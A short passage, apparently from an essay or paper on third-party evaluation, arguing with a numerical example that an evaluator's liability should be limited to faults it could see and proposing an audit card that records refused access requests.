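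Limiting liability to faults the evaluator could have found would avoid some of this harm. The evaluator at the start of this section, which sees only half of what it needs, expects to lose 0.24 units if it pays for every missed fault, but 0.09 if it pays only for those in the half it can see. Its effort is 0.40 in both cases, because searching harder can't reveal faults in the half the developer withholds. The extra 0.15 units of expected loss would only raise its fee or lead it to refuse the job. But limiting liability this way requires someone to establish afterwards what the evaluator could see, and an audit card that lists every refused request for access would be the natural record to check.
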